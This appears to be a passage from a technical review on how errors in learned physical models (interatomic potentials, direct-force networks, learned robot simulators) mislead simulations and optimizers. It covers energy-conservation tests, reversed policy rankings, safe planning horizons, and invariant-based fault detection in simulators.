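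The ranking can change if the potential softens some materials more than others. Suppose the potential correctly predicts a barrier of 0.40 eV for material A but underestimates material B's 0.55 eV barrier by 30%. B's predicted barrier is then 0.385 eV, so the search ranks B above A. If D₀ is the same for both, ions in the real material B diffuse about 340 times more slowly than in A. The measured errors suggest that a search would favour materials with underestimated barriers, but the barrier tests did not check this directly. They compared predictions with DFT on a fixed set of paths, not on materials selected by a search.

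Orb-v3 and SevenNet correctly sorted more than 82% of the paths in Bheemaguli and colleagues' test into good and bad conductors, using a limit of 0.50 eV. But good conductors may be rare in a large search. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are good and the potential classifies 82% of each kind correctly, it accepts 41 good candidates and 171 bad ones. This still raises the share of good candidates from 5% to 19%, and researchers can check the accepted ones with DFT, but they would miss the nine good candidates that the potential rejected.

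Researchers disagree about how much correction the potentials need. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Solid Ion Conductors* (2025) reports that the MatterSim potential predicts ion transport with high precision. *High-Throughput NEB for Li-Ion Conductor Discovery via Fine-Tuned CHGNet Potential* (2025) instead retrains CHGNet on DFT calculations of ions partway between sites before using it to predict barriers. The added calculations provide training examples where Deng and colleagues found them missing.

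### Models that predict forces directly

Some networks output the forces on the atoms directly, without calculating them from an energy. They avoid differentiating the energy, which would make a prediction take two to three times as much computation. But nothing guarantees that the predicted forces are the gradient of any energy function.

A particle on a spring that can move in two directions shows the consequence. Suppose a network predicts

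f_x = −kx − εy and f_y = −ky + εx,

where k is the correct stiffness and ε is a small error. No energy function has these forces as its negative gradient, because that would require ∂f_x/∂y and ∂f_y/∂x to be equal, and here they are −ε and +ε. A particle that circles anticlockwise gains energy on every turn, and one that circles clockwise loses it. With ε equal to 0.4% of k, the gain is 2.5% per turn, and the energy doubles after about 28 turns. An error of 0.4% in k itself would change the frequency by only 0.2% and leave the energy constant.

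Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured this effect in liquid water. They trained networks of the same type to predict either an energy or the forces directly. The direct model had a mean force error of 24.8 meV/Å, compared with 19.4 for the energy-based model. The asymmetric part of the direct model's force derivatives, the counterpart of ε/k, was only about 0.4%. Even so, water simulated with the direct model heated up by about 7 K per picosecond, while the temperature with the energy-based model fluctuated around its starting value. The heating was ten times faster with ORB, a general-purpose direct model that had not been trained on the water data.

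Simulators often use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold a temperature. A strong thermostat that acted on each atom separately kept the direct model's water within about 0.1 K of the target but slowed diffusion by a factor of about five. A thermostat that acted only on the total kinetic energy disturbed the motion less but could not keep the different kinds of atoms at the same temperature. With ORB, the average temperature was only 1 K too high, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold.

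Bigi and colleagues recommend training one network to predict both an energy and direct forces. Their simulation used the fast direct forces for most steps and corrected them with the energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. Bigi and colleagues also expect the heating to become less severe as direct models become more accurate.

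For direct models, checking energy conservation tests the force law as well as the program. The DFT forces they approximate come from an energy function, so if a simulation still heats up with smaller time steps, the predicted forces are wrong.

### The conservation tests of eSEN

Calculating forces from a predicted potential energy is not enough to keep the total energy constant in a simulation, because velocity Verlet also needs the potential energy to be smooth. Some networks, for example, consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When two atoms swap places in the ranking, the predicted energy can jump. The forces are derivatives on either side of the jump and do not include it, so the total energy changes with each jump.

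Fu and colleagues trained several versions of eSEN, each with one design choice changed. They then ran 81 simulations of inorganic materials for 100 picoseconds each, with no thermostat. The table lists some of the versions.

| Version of eSEN | Mean force error on test data | Conserved energy in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 meV/Å | yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 meV/Å | no |
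| Limited number of neighbours | 44.11 meV/Å | no |
| No smoothing at the distance cutoff | 44.69 meV/Å | no |
| Different distance functions (Bessel) | 44.83 meV/Å | yes |

The force errors are within 3% of one another and don't show which versions conserve energy. The direct version even has the smallest error.

A model that fails the conservation test can also predict other properties less accurately. Fu and colleagues compared eSEN with eqV2, a direct-force model trained on the same data. The two were similarly good at identifying stable materials, with eSEN scoring 0.831 and eqV2 0.815, where 1 is perfect. But eqV2's error on thermal conductivity, which depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy, was about five times as large (1.676 against 0.340).

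Vibration frequencies also depend on how the forces change over small distances. The usual method shifts an atom by 0.01 Å and divides the change in the forces by the shift, which magnifies small irregularities in them. The direct model Orb had a mean error of 309 K in the highest frequency with this shift and 61 K with a shift of 0.2 Å, which is still about three times eSEN's error.

Among models that passed the conservation test, those with lower error on test data usually predicted thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy better. This relationship was weaker among models that failed. The evidence is a correlation across a modest number of models, and the developers of one of them collected it. Still, it gives researchers a reason to run the conservation test before relying on test error.

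The test does not rank the models that pass it, and calculating forces from an energy does not ensure accuracy. M3GNet calculates forces this way, but its mean error in the highest vibration frequency was 98 K, nearly five times eSEN's.

### What a low test error guarantees

Ananth and Yue (2026) proved in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that small average errors in energy and force do not ensure a correct simulation. A simulation with a thermostat should visit every arrangement of the atoms with the probability given by V. A low average error ensures accuracy for typical arrangements, but the simulation can still be almost entirely wrong, even when the potential is smooth and the forces are correctly derived from it.

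A learned potential that conserves energy exactly can still have a false energy minimum in a region that the test data almost never include. Suppose a real material with 100 atoms visits such a region with probability e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. No test set will contain an example from it. If the learned potential is too low there by 2k_B T per atom, which is only about 0.05 eV at room temperature, it multiplies the region's weight by e^(200). The region is then e^(100) times as likely as all the typical arrangements together, so the simulated material ends up there if the run is long enough.

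In another construction, the potential matches every training energy and force exactly, but each training example lies in its own false basin. A simulation that starts from a training example stays trapped there for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. The simulation's long-run probabilities are correct, but no practical run is long enough to reach them.

These are worst cases built for the proofs, and Ananth and Yue stress that they do not show how often trained potentials fail in this way. Real networks are also more restricted in form, with energies that depend on each atom's surroundings. Under some further assumptions, such networks can still have a false minimum, although the test data may be more likely to reveal it.

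If the error in the total energy never exceeds δ for any arrangement of the atoms, the learned and correct probabilities of any event differ by at most 2δ/(k_B T). To keep this difference below 10 percentage points at 300 K, δ must be at most 1.3 meV for the whole system, or 0.013 meV per atom for 100 atoms. The energy-based water model of Bigi and colleagues has an average error of 0.55 meV per atom, about 40 times the limit for 100 atoms. A simulation can still give useful results without meeting this condition.

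A weaker condition also rules out false minima that hold most of the probability. The potential must be accurate for typical arrangements and never much too low anywhere else. It can be far too high elsewhere, although a false barrier could then trap the simulation. Some potentials include a repulsion between atoms that come very close together, which prevents false minima at very short distances but not at ordinary ones.

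Energy conservation is a useful requirement for a force model, because a model that doesn't conserve energy can heat a simulated liquid by several kelvins per picosecond. But a model can conserve energy exactly and still be wrong, for example if its potential is softened or has a false minimum. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking energy drift separately from errors outside the training data, and testing each potential on the property the simulation is meant to predict.

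## How an optimizer uses a conservative model's errors

A model's test error is usually an average over recorded motions or sample states. But an optimizer compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, so it favours plans whose predicted scores are too high. This applies to conservative models, which conserve energy, as much as to any other model.

### Picking the best of many predictions

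Suppose 1,000 plans are all equally good, and the model's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The average error is close to zero, but the highest of the 1,000 scores is, on average, 3.2 points too high. With only ten plans, it would be 1.5 points too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces it to the inequality

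E[max X_a] ≥ max E[X_a],

where X_a is the estimated score of plan a and E denotes an average over the errors.

If all the plans are equally good, the error only makes the chosen plan look better than it is. Otherwise, it can also lead the optimizer to choose a worse one. In an example from the overview, a learner can end a game with a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many possible actions. Each action pays a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the learner tries ten of these actions once each, the best result averages 1.4. Moving on then looks much better than ending the game, although it is slightly worse on average.

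The errors of a physical model are systematic, so they do not average out over repeated simulations. A model without friction overrates every plan that builds up a swing over a long time, and an optimizer will reliably find such a plan if it is among the options. Suppose a model scores 99% of plans correctly but rates the remaining 1% above all the others. A plan chosen at random is overrated 1% of the time, but an optimizer that compares 500 random plans picks an overrated one 99.3% of the time. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point about learned simulators in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Training minimizes the average error, but the quality of the optimizer's plan depends on the worst error it can exploit.

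Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, measured this effect on five simulated tasks. A planner searched for good actions using either the simulator or neural networks trained on recordings from it. The planner rarely overestimated its reward when it used the simulator, but often did when it used the networks. In one task, the planner had to catch a ball in a cup. The networks predicted collisions between ball and cup on ordinary trajectories, but the planner found actions that the networks predicted would move the ball through the bottom of the cup. For a simulated humanoid, it found actions that the networks predicted would let the figure float in mid-air.

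Lutter and colleagues also found that test error was a poor predictor of planning performance. When they trained the networks to predict more steps ahead, test error kept falling, but beyond a certain point the planner earned less reward.

### Reversed rankings

An overrated score does not always change the decision. If a model adds ten points to every plan, the best plan still comes out on top. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by the order of the scores. They consider policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

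J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

The definition requires only that such a pair exists. Whether an optimizer chooses the worse policy depends on which policies it compares and how thoroughly it searches.

The theorems exclude trivial models, which give every policy in the set the same value, and pairs of equivalent models, which rank all the policies in the same order. For any other pair, Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a reversal exists in the set of all non-stationary policies, which may change their action probabilities over time. They prove the same for any set of stationary policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy and all those that differ from it only slightly.

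The proof for open sets treats the action probabilities as coordinates. At each point, J_model and J_real each have a gradient, the direction in which the value rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point in the same direction, some small change in the probabilities raises J_model and lowers J_real. For example, if J_model depends only on the first coordinate and J_real only on the second, one can increase the first and decrease the second. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open set, the models must rank all policies alike, because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

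Considering only good policies does not help, because the set of policies whose value is within a given distance of the best also contains an open subset. However, the theorem does not give the size of the reversal, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

An engineer who compares a finite list of policies avoids these theorems but gets no general guarantee. A guarantee does exist for errors in the reward function: Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, every finite set of policies allows a reward function that changes the ranking without causing a reversal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show with a counterexample that the corresponding statement for models is false. In their example, one policy earns a reward of 1 in both of two states, another earns 0 in both, and a third earns 1 in one state and 0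 in the other. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the model predicts about movement between the states, so no model can change the ranking.

This negative result is weaker than it may sound, because exploitation is impossible in the counterexample. Some finite lists are safe and others are not, and what conditions would separate them is still an open question.

### A safe planning horizon

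Large reversals can be ruled out if the model is accurate and the plan does not look too far ahead. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any set of next states, for any current state and action. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count. The model's value for any policy is then wrong by at most

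B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

For the model to prefer one policy by more than ε while the other is better by more than ε in reality, the errors in the two values must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon:

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

If δ is 1% and the engineer tolerates reversals of up to one step's full reward (ε = 1), the safe horizon H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so a model 100 times as accurate allows plans about nine times as long. No longer horizon can be guaranteed without further information, because for some pairs of models a reversal larger than ε appears as soon as the horizon exceeds H.

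The formula offers almost no protection for a mechanical model without random disturbances. Such a model assigns probability 1 to a single next state. If the real system moves to a different state, however close, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε steps. Random disturbances can reduce δ by spreading the probability over many states.

All these results assume a finite number of states and actions, but the position and velocity of a block on a spring vary continuously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave the continuous case to future work. The theorems therefore don't prove that a reversal exists for the oscillator, although one is easy to construct.

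### Two models that both conserve energy

One can infer from the theorems, although they do not address the question directly, that reversals can occur even when the model and the real system both conserve energy. The theorems apply to every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models with finitely many states and actions, including pairs that conserve energy. Conservation could prevent reversals only by forcing the two models to rank all policies in the same order.

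A model can conserve energy exactly and still rank actions wrongly. For example, a puck glides without friction towards a junction, where a force steers it into a loop on the left or the right. The force acts at right angles to the motion, so it does no work. Only the left loop earns a reward. If the modeller has swapped the two steering commands, the kinetic energy is constant in both the model and reality, but the model ranks steering right above steering left. The example has three states (the junction and the two loops) and two actions, so it satisfies the assumptions of the theorems.

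### A cheap motor and a strong one

The undamped oscillator gives an example of a reversal in which the motors do work. The real system is the driven block from the section on friction, and the model omits the friction. An optimizer has to make the block swing at least 0.3 m to either side within 65 seconds. It can choose a weak motor that pushes with 0.1 N or a strong one that pushes with 1 N, both at the block's natural frequency. Success earns 10 points, using the weak motor deducts 1 point, and using the strong one deducts 5.

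| | Model without friction | Real oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | reaches 0.3 m after 60 s | levels off at 0.05 m |
| Strong motor | reaches 0.3 m after 6 s | reaches 0.3 m after 9.2 s |
| Score of the weak motor | 9 | −1 |
| Score of the strong motor | 5 | 5 |

The optimizer chooses the weak motor, which cannot complete the task in reality. The model conserves energy with either motor, and each does 4.5 joules of work in the model, so a penalty on the motor's energy use would not change the choice.

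The same model would rank the motors correctly if the block only had to swing 0.04 m to either side. The weak motor would then be the right choice both in the model, where it would succeed after 8 seconds, and in reality, where it would take 16.

An engineer can sometimes also compensate for a wrong model by changing the optimization problem. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example in which the real system, left alone, moves away from zero, while the model returns to it. The control input is also nearly twice as strong in reality as in the model. With a suitable penalty term, optimizing with the model still recovers the best control for the real system.

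### What a better integrator removes

With Euler's rule, the same optimizer can also exploit energy from numerical error. The next table shows how long the weak motor takes to reach 0.3 m with a simulation step of 0.01 seconds. When the model includes friction, leapfrog steps alternate with exact friction steps, as described earlier.

| | Euler's rule | Leapfrog |
|---|---|---|
| Friction left out | about 7 s | about 60 s |
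| Correct friction included | about 8 s | never |

Only the simulation with leapfrog and the correct friction gives the right answer. Adding friction doesn't fix the simulation that uses Euler's rule, because the rule adds energy faster than friction removes it. Switching to leapfrog removes this numerical energy, but without friction the weak motor still appears to meet the deadline, so the optimizer makes the same wrong choice as it does with Euler's rule.

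A limited search of preprints found no experiment that varied the integrator's quality and the model's error separately while an optimizer chose the plans, though a few came close. *Tailoring Solution Accuracy for Fast Whole-body Model Predictive Control of Legged Robots* (2024) varied the time step and the accuracy of the solver that computes a robot's movements, but not the errors in the physical model. The potential gain in success from a more accurate solver fell from 67% with 20-millisecond steps to 1% with 50-millisecond steps. Lutter and colleagues also compared several time steps, but they trained new networks for each, so the integrator's error and the model's error changed together.

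*DreamSAC* (2026) trains a policy inside a learned Hamiltonian model. It fits the model with Euler steps to keep the learning stable, but uses leapfrog steps when training the policy. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and relies on a small time step to limit it.

*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) adds an energy term to the training of a learned model for tasks in which a robot pushes or slides objects. The term is meant to stop the policy from exploiting "free energy" from integration errors. A better integrator would address the same problem, and with either one a policy could still exploit a wrong mass or friction coefficient.

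### A walking robot trained in a learned simulator

Two recent robot experiments show how errors in a model affect a policy optimized in it. Neither used a simulator that conserves energy by construction, so they provide no evidence about the value of energy conservation.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its developers had released one trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh trained three new versions of the network on that recording, then trained a walking policy inside each. The policies trained on 4,096 simulated robots at a time, for 100 steps (two seconds) per update. Singh then tested the policies in a conventional physics simulation of the robot.

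All three policies fell in every one of their 80 test episodes, although the learned simulators had predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the physics simulation, so the simulation's difficulty alone does not explain the falls. A policy that Singh trained inside the released network fell in 10% of episodes.

The failed policies also had higher imagined scores (3.8 to 5.1) than the policy from the released network (2.1). This resembles a reversed ranking but does not strictly meet the definition by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, because each score comes from a different simulator.

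Singh found several reasons for the failures. The recording contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of them to learn from. The policies also moved into unfamiliar territory, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the developers' policy. Singh calls this model exploitation, because training found a region where the simulator was wrong in the policy's favour.

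Singh also trained a version of the simulator that was too pessimistic. It had five prediction heads and penalized the policy when they disagreed. It predicted a fall by about step 17 in every imagined episode. One policy trained in this simulator stood still, and another fell in every test episode.

More accurate predictions did not lead to better walking. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original network, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies. The main planned tests of which measurements predict good walking were inconclusive. In a secondary test, running the developers' policy inside each copy ranked the copies better than their eight-step error did. Singh cautions that this test may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original network.

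Making the predictions more consistent with physics did not always help. When Singh forced the predicted joint angles to follow from the predicted joint speeds, the error after 368 steps grew by a factor of 2.3. The relation is only approximate at 50 steps per second, so enforcing it exactly introduced a new error.

Singh audited one robot with one gait on flat ground, using a hand-built physics simulation rather than a real robot. The three simulators that failed were trained on only about 8,000 steps of data, 0.13% of what the developers report using, and did not penalize uncertain predictions. The audit therefore clearly shows that learned simulators can fail, but not how often they do.

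Dann and colleagues suggest training the simulator against the policy that exposes its largest error. For a real system M and a simulator M̂, they minimize the maximum of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)| over all policies π, where V_π is the policy's value. They prove that finding the worst policy is a reinforcement-learning problem whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's one-step error. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It needs measurements from the real system in those regions, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect.

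### A robotic fish and its fluid model

Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*. They trained a controller for a soft robotic fish, whose single motor bends its tail by pulling on tendons.

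Their simulator calculates the force of the water from the tail's current velocity and ignores the wake left by earlier strokes. The thrust is proportional to the square of

v = 2πAf,

where A is the amplitude of the stroke and f its frequency. A stroke of 20 mm at 1 Hz therefore gives the same thrust as a flutter of 2 mm at 10 Hz. A real fish gets its thrust from vortices that depend on how the flow develops over time, so there is no reason to expect the two strokes to be equally effective in water.

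When the policy controlled the motor angle directly, it learned the fast flutter. Maloney and colleagues had fitted the fluid model to tail motions between 1 and 4 Hz, but only 44% of the power in this policy's tail velocity was below 4 Hz. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency. The researchers therefore had the policy set the parameters of a rhythmic signal with a maximum frequency, which raised the share of power below 4 Hz to 97% in simulation.

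Maloney and colleagues ran this restricted policy on the real fish in an outdoor pool without further tuning. In 22 undisturbed trials, it came within 5 cm of the target 11 times and within 20 cm 13 times. In 8 disturbed trials, it came within 5 cm 5 times and within 20 cm 7 times. The simulated motor followed commands almost perfectly, while the real one was weaker and responded about 14 milliseconds late. They measured these differences only after the pool trials. The policy worked reasonably well despite large errors in both the fluid and the motor models.

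Maloney and colleagues suggest that a policy will exploit any difference its simulator cannot represent, but they say their experiments do not prove this. They never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. The simulated comparison was also uncontrolled, because the policies had trained with different fluid and motor models. Even the restricted policy did not stay entirely within the tested range on the real fish, where at least 62% of its velocity power was below 4 Hz. Part of the shortfall came from a wrong setting that made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high.

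The safe-horizon formula suggests why such a restriction can help, at least in a system with finitely many states and actions. Because δ is the largest error over all available actions, removing the actions that the model predicts worst can lower δ and lengthen the safe horizon. Reversals can still occur among the remaining policies, but a lower δ reduces the guaranteed limit on their size. Measuring how much the restriction contributed on the fish would require training both policies in the same simulator and running both in the pool.

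## Tests that compare the model with measurements

An engineer can look for errors in a model before an optimizer exploits them. The easiest test is to calculate the model's energy H_m from a recording of the real system's free motion and plot it against time. The table shows this measured-path test applied to errors from earlier sections.

| Error in the model | H_m along the real path |
|---|---|
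| Block on a spring, mass 10% too large | varies by 10%, twice per period |
| Block on a spring, mass and stiffness both 10% too large | constant |
| Block of 1 kg, friction of 0.2 kg/s left out | halves every 3.5 s |
| Two blocks, weak joining spring left out | varies by 1% |
| Swinging arm, mass 0.5 kg instead of 1 kg | constant |
| Foucault's pendulum, Earth's rotation left out | constant |

The shape of the curve helps the engineer find the cause. A wrong ratio of mass to stiffness makes H_m rise and fall with each swing, while friction makes it decline. If both errors are present, the engineer can compare H_m at successive turning points, where the block is momentarily at rest and the modelled mass doesn't matter. Any decline from one turning point to the next is a real loss of energy.

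A sensor error can look like an error in the model. A velocity sensor that reads 5% too high raises the calculated kinetic energy by about 10%, just as a mass that is 10% too large would. The engineer can check the sensor by comparing its readings with velocities calculated from the measured positions.

Three of the six errors leave H_m constant because the real motion conserves the difference between the two energy functions, as shown earlier with Poisson brackets.

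### Adding the motor's work

The engineer can't determine the scale of the masses from free motion, but can test it by recording the motor's torque as well as the arm's motion. The power balance requires the model's energy to rise by the motor's work minus the losses. When the motor slowly lifts the real 1 kg arm to the horizontal, it does 9.8 joules of work, but the energy in the 0.5 kg model rises by only 4.9 joules. Without friction, the ratio of the two figures is the factor by which the modelled mass is too small.

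If the joint has friction, the engineer can separate the friction loss from the change in potential energy by lifting the arm and then lowering it. Suppose friction resists with a constant torque of 0.5 N·m, so the arm loses 0.8 joules over a quarter turn. The motor then does 10.6 joules of work on the way up and absorbs 9.0 joules on the way down. The average of these is the change in potential energy, 9.8 joules, and half their difference is the friction loss in each direction. This assumes that friction is equally strong both ways, which may not be true of a gearbox under load.

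The test is no more accurate than the torque measurement, and it does not detect forces that do no work, such as the Coriolis force on Foucault's pendulum.

The power balance holds exactly at every instant, but recordings are separate samples, so the engineer has to estimate the work done between them. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, measured how much this estimate matters. They simulated the Acrobot, a standard test system consisting of a double pendulum with a motor at the joint between its two links. They added friction at both joints and random motor torques. A program searched the recorded states and torques for a combination of terms that balanced at every step, without being given the energy formula or the friction.

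The program found a clear balance in 14 of 15 configurations when it averaged the power at the start and end of each step, and the implied friction coefficients were within 0.33% of the true values. When it used only the power at the start of each step, it found a clear balance in 2 of the 15, with friction coefficients wrong by up to 96%. The data had no noise, so the difference came entirely from how the program added up the work.

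### Fifteen faults in two simulators

In the study's main experiment, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael searched for faults in simulators. They used two systems, the Acrobot and Reacher. Reacher is a two-link arm that moves its fingertip towards a target. For each system, they wrote down equations that a correct simulator must satisfy. For the Acrobot, these were cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for each of its two angles, and constant energy when the motor is off. Reacher's equations included two that give the fingertip's position from the joint angles and link lengths.

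They then injected fifteen faults, one at a time:

- seven wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8, or a wrong link length
- a missing Coriolis term and an unwanted constant torque
- Euler's rule in place of a more accurate integrator, and a time step of 0.2 instead of 0.005
- four errors in the reported observations, such as two swapped entries

A simulator with a wrong mass still conserves the energy calculated with that mass, so the test applies the correct energy formula to the simulator's motion. The measured-path test does the reverse, applying the faulty model's formula to the correct motion. For each equation, a statistical test compares the size of the violations in the faulty simulator with their size in a correct one.

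The table gives results for faulty and correct simulators started from the same states. The paired-run comparison checks matching samples for differences, while the general statistical tests compare the overall distributions of states.

| Method | Faults detected, no noise | Faults detected, noise 0.001 | Names the violated equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference equations | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | yes |
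| Comparison of paired runs | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | no |
| Three general statistical tests | 6 to 8 of 15 | 6 to 8 of 15 | no |

The reference equations were not the most sensitive method in noisy data, but they located every fault they detected. They also don't require the two simulators to start from the same states. When the starting states differed, they still detected and located all fifteen faults in noiseless data and raised no false alarm on either of two correct simulators. The general tests raised a false alarm on a correct Acrobot because of the difference in starting states.

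The ability to locate faults comes mainly from the choice of equations. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied a standard statistical test to the violations of each equation instead of the raw states, the test located 14 of the 15 faults.

A second stage identifies the wrong constant. A program searches the faulty simulator's motion for a conserved quantity, then compares that quantity with the energy formula while varying one constant at a time. Without noise, this stage identified all seven wrong constants, with errors of at most about one part in 10 million. With noise of 0.001, it identified only two, both link lengths in Reacher, which follow from geometry, not energy. For the Acrobot's constants, it failed even at noise of 0.00001. The study therefore recommends the second stage for comparing simulators, not for recordings from real machines.

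The detection stage tolerates more noise, but its sensitivity depends on the equation. With noise of 0.001, the smallest detectable error was 0.1% for a link length in Reacher and 10% for a mass in the Acrobot. The geometric equations can be checked at each instant, but an energy error appears only as a variation over time, which noise also produces.

Some errors would go undetected even without noise. If every mass and moment of inertia in the Acrobot were 30% too large, its free motion and the result of the energy test would be unchanged. The fifteen faults did not include such a case.

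### A term missing from the equations

The missing Coriolis term differs from the missing couplings in earlier sections. If a term is left out of the energy function before the equations of motion are derived, the model still conserves its own energy. Dropping a term from the finished equations usually destroys conservation, because the remaining terms no longer cancel in the energy balance.

Gymnasium, the software library that provides the Acrobot, includes a variant that lacks the term

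m₂l₁l_c (dθ₁/dt)² sin θ₂

in the equation for the second joint. Here m₂ is the second link's mass, l₁ the first link's length and l_c the distance from the second joint to the second link's centre of mass. Dropping the term has the same effect as a hidden motor that applies this torque at the second joint. With the standard values, m₂l₁l_c is 0.5. If both joints turn at 2 rad/s and the second is bent at a right angle, the hidden motor supplies 4 watts.

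The second stage of the test found no quantity that this variant clearly conserves, so it did not identify a constant as the cause of the fault. It also correctly identified no constant for the six other faults that affected an equation with adjustable constants but were not caused by one.

A simulator's own energy check can catch this kind of error, but the engineer may mistake the energy drift for integration error. In a 40-second run that started close to the hanging position with the motor off, the correct Acrobot's energy drifted by 0.065% with a time step of 0.2 and by 0.00007% with a step of 0.05. Without the Coriolis term, the drift levelled off near 0.017%, however small the step. A drift that does not shrink with the step therefore suggests an error in the equations.

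A model can still conserve energy after terms are dropped from its equations. Omitting one of the two Coriolis terms from the equations of Foucault's pendulum makes the energy vary, but omitting both leaves it constant.

### How a coarse time step hides a wrong mass

Gymnasium runs the Acrobot with a time step of 0.2, at which the energy of even a correct simulation drifts by 0.36% over 100 seconds. With this step, the test could not locate errors of up to 30% in a mass or a link length. The 30% mass error made the energy violation 3.3 times as large, but the result narrowly missed the test's 1% significance level. With a step of 0.05, the drift fell to 0.0004%, and the test located errors as small as 0.1%.

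A better integrator helps to find model errors, although it cannot correct them. An engineer with a trusted simulator can also start the model and the simulator from the same state and compare their paths directly. At the coarse time step, this comparison revealed the 30% mass error at once.

In chaotic systems, a direct comparison is reliable only over a short time. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven simulated environments and found no change in the physics. But on a cart with a double pendulum, some releases produced very different motions. Their first steps differed by only 2 parts in 10¹⁶, a rounding error that grew about tenfold every 32 steps.

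The comparison of releases also uncovered a small inconsistency in Reacher, which reports the joint angles from the end of a time step but the fingertip's position from slightly earlier. The resulting error, about 6 × 10⁻⁹, is too small to affect training. The inconsistency stood out because two equations were violated far more than the others, which an overall accuracy score would not have shown.

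All these tests need a trusted reference. For a simulator, this can be the published equations or an earlier release. For a real machine, it can sometimes be a recording. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe Willems' fundamental lemma, a result for linear systems. If the input in one long recording varies enough, every shorter recording from the same system is a weighted sum of stretches cut from the long one. For the block on a spring with one motor, checking whether a 20-sample recording is such a sum requires a reference recording of at least 43 samples. The check could reveal that the friction has changed since the reference recording, even if the mass and stiffness are unknown. In its exact form, it assumes a linear system and noiseless data.

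### Physical equations in prediction and training

Researchers often add physical equations to a network's training, hoping to improve its predictions. Sivaranjani and colleagues expect a model with physical constraints to generalise better, even if it fits the training data slightly less well. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, also see potential benefits but warn that strong assumptions can prevent a model from representing behaviour that departs from the assumed laws.

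Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained 84 networks to predict the Acrobot's motion, most of them with a penalty for violating the reference equations. No strength of the penalty kept the predictions accurate for longer. Without the penalty, predictions stayed within a set error for about 46 steps on average. The strongest penalty shortened this by 37 steps and made the one-step error 64 times as large. Among the networks trained without the penalty, one-step error was a better guide to long-run accuracy than violations of the equations were.

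The result applies to a penalty on one type of network and one system. Building the structure into the network could still help, as in the pendulum experiment by Kemunto and her co-authors, where the energy error stayed bounded.

In another experiment, a controller learned to swing the Acrobot up with guidance from an energy function. At each step, the controller earned a bonus if the energy moved closer to the value needed at the top. This form of bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The controller lost one point per step until the Acrobot succeeded, so scores closer to zero are better.

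| Source of the bonus | Average score during training |
|---|---|
| No bonus | −147.8 |
| Correct energy function | −91.3 |
| Second link's mass 10% too large | −90.8 |
| Second link's mass 30% too large | −88.6 |
| Second link's mass 100% too large | −90.8 |
| Second link's mass 300% too large | −100.5 |

An energy function with twice the correct mass worked as well as the correct one, so successful training is poor evidence that a mass is right. However, the controller was trained in the correct simulator, and the wrong mass affected only the bonus. The experiment does not show that a controller trained entirely in a simulator with the wrong mass would work on the real machine.

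### Why fitting constants can hide missing physics

When a test reveals a mismatch, adjusting the model's constants to fit the data corrects the model if its equations are right and only the constants are wrong. If the equations lack a term, the fit changes the constants to compensate for the missing term.

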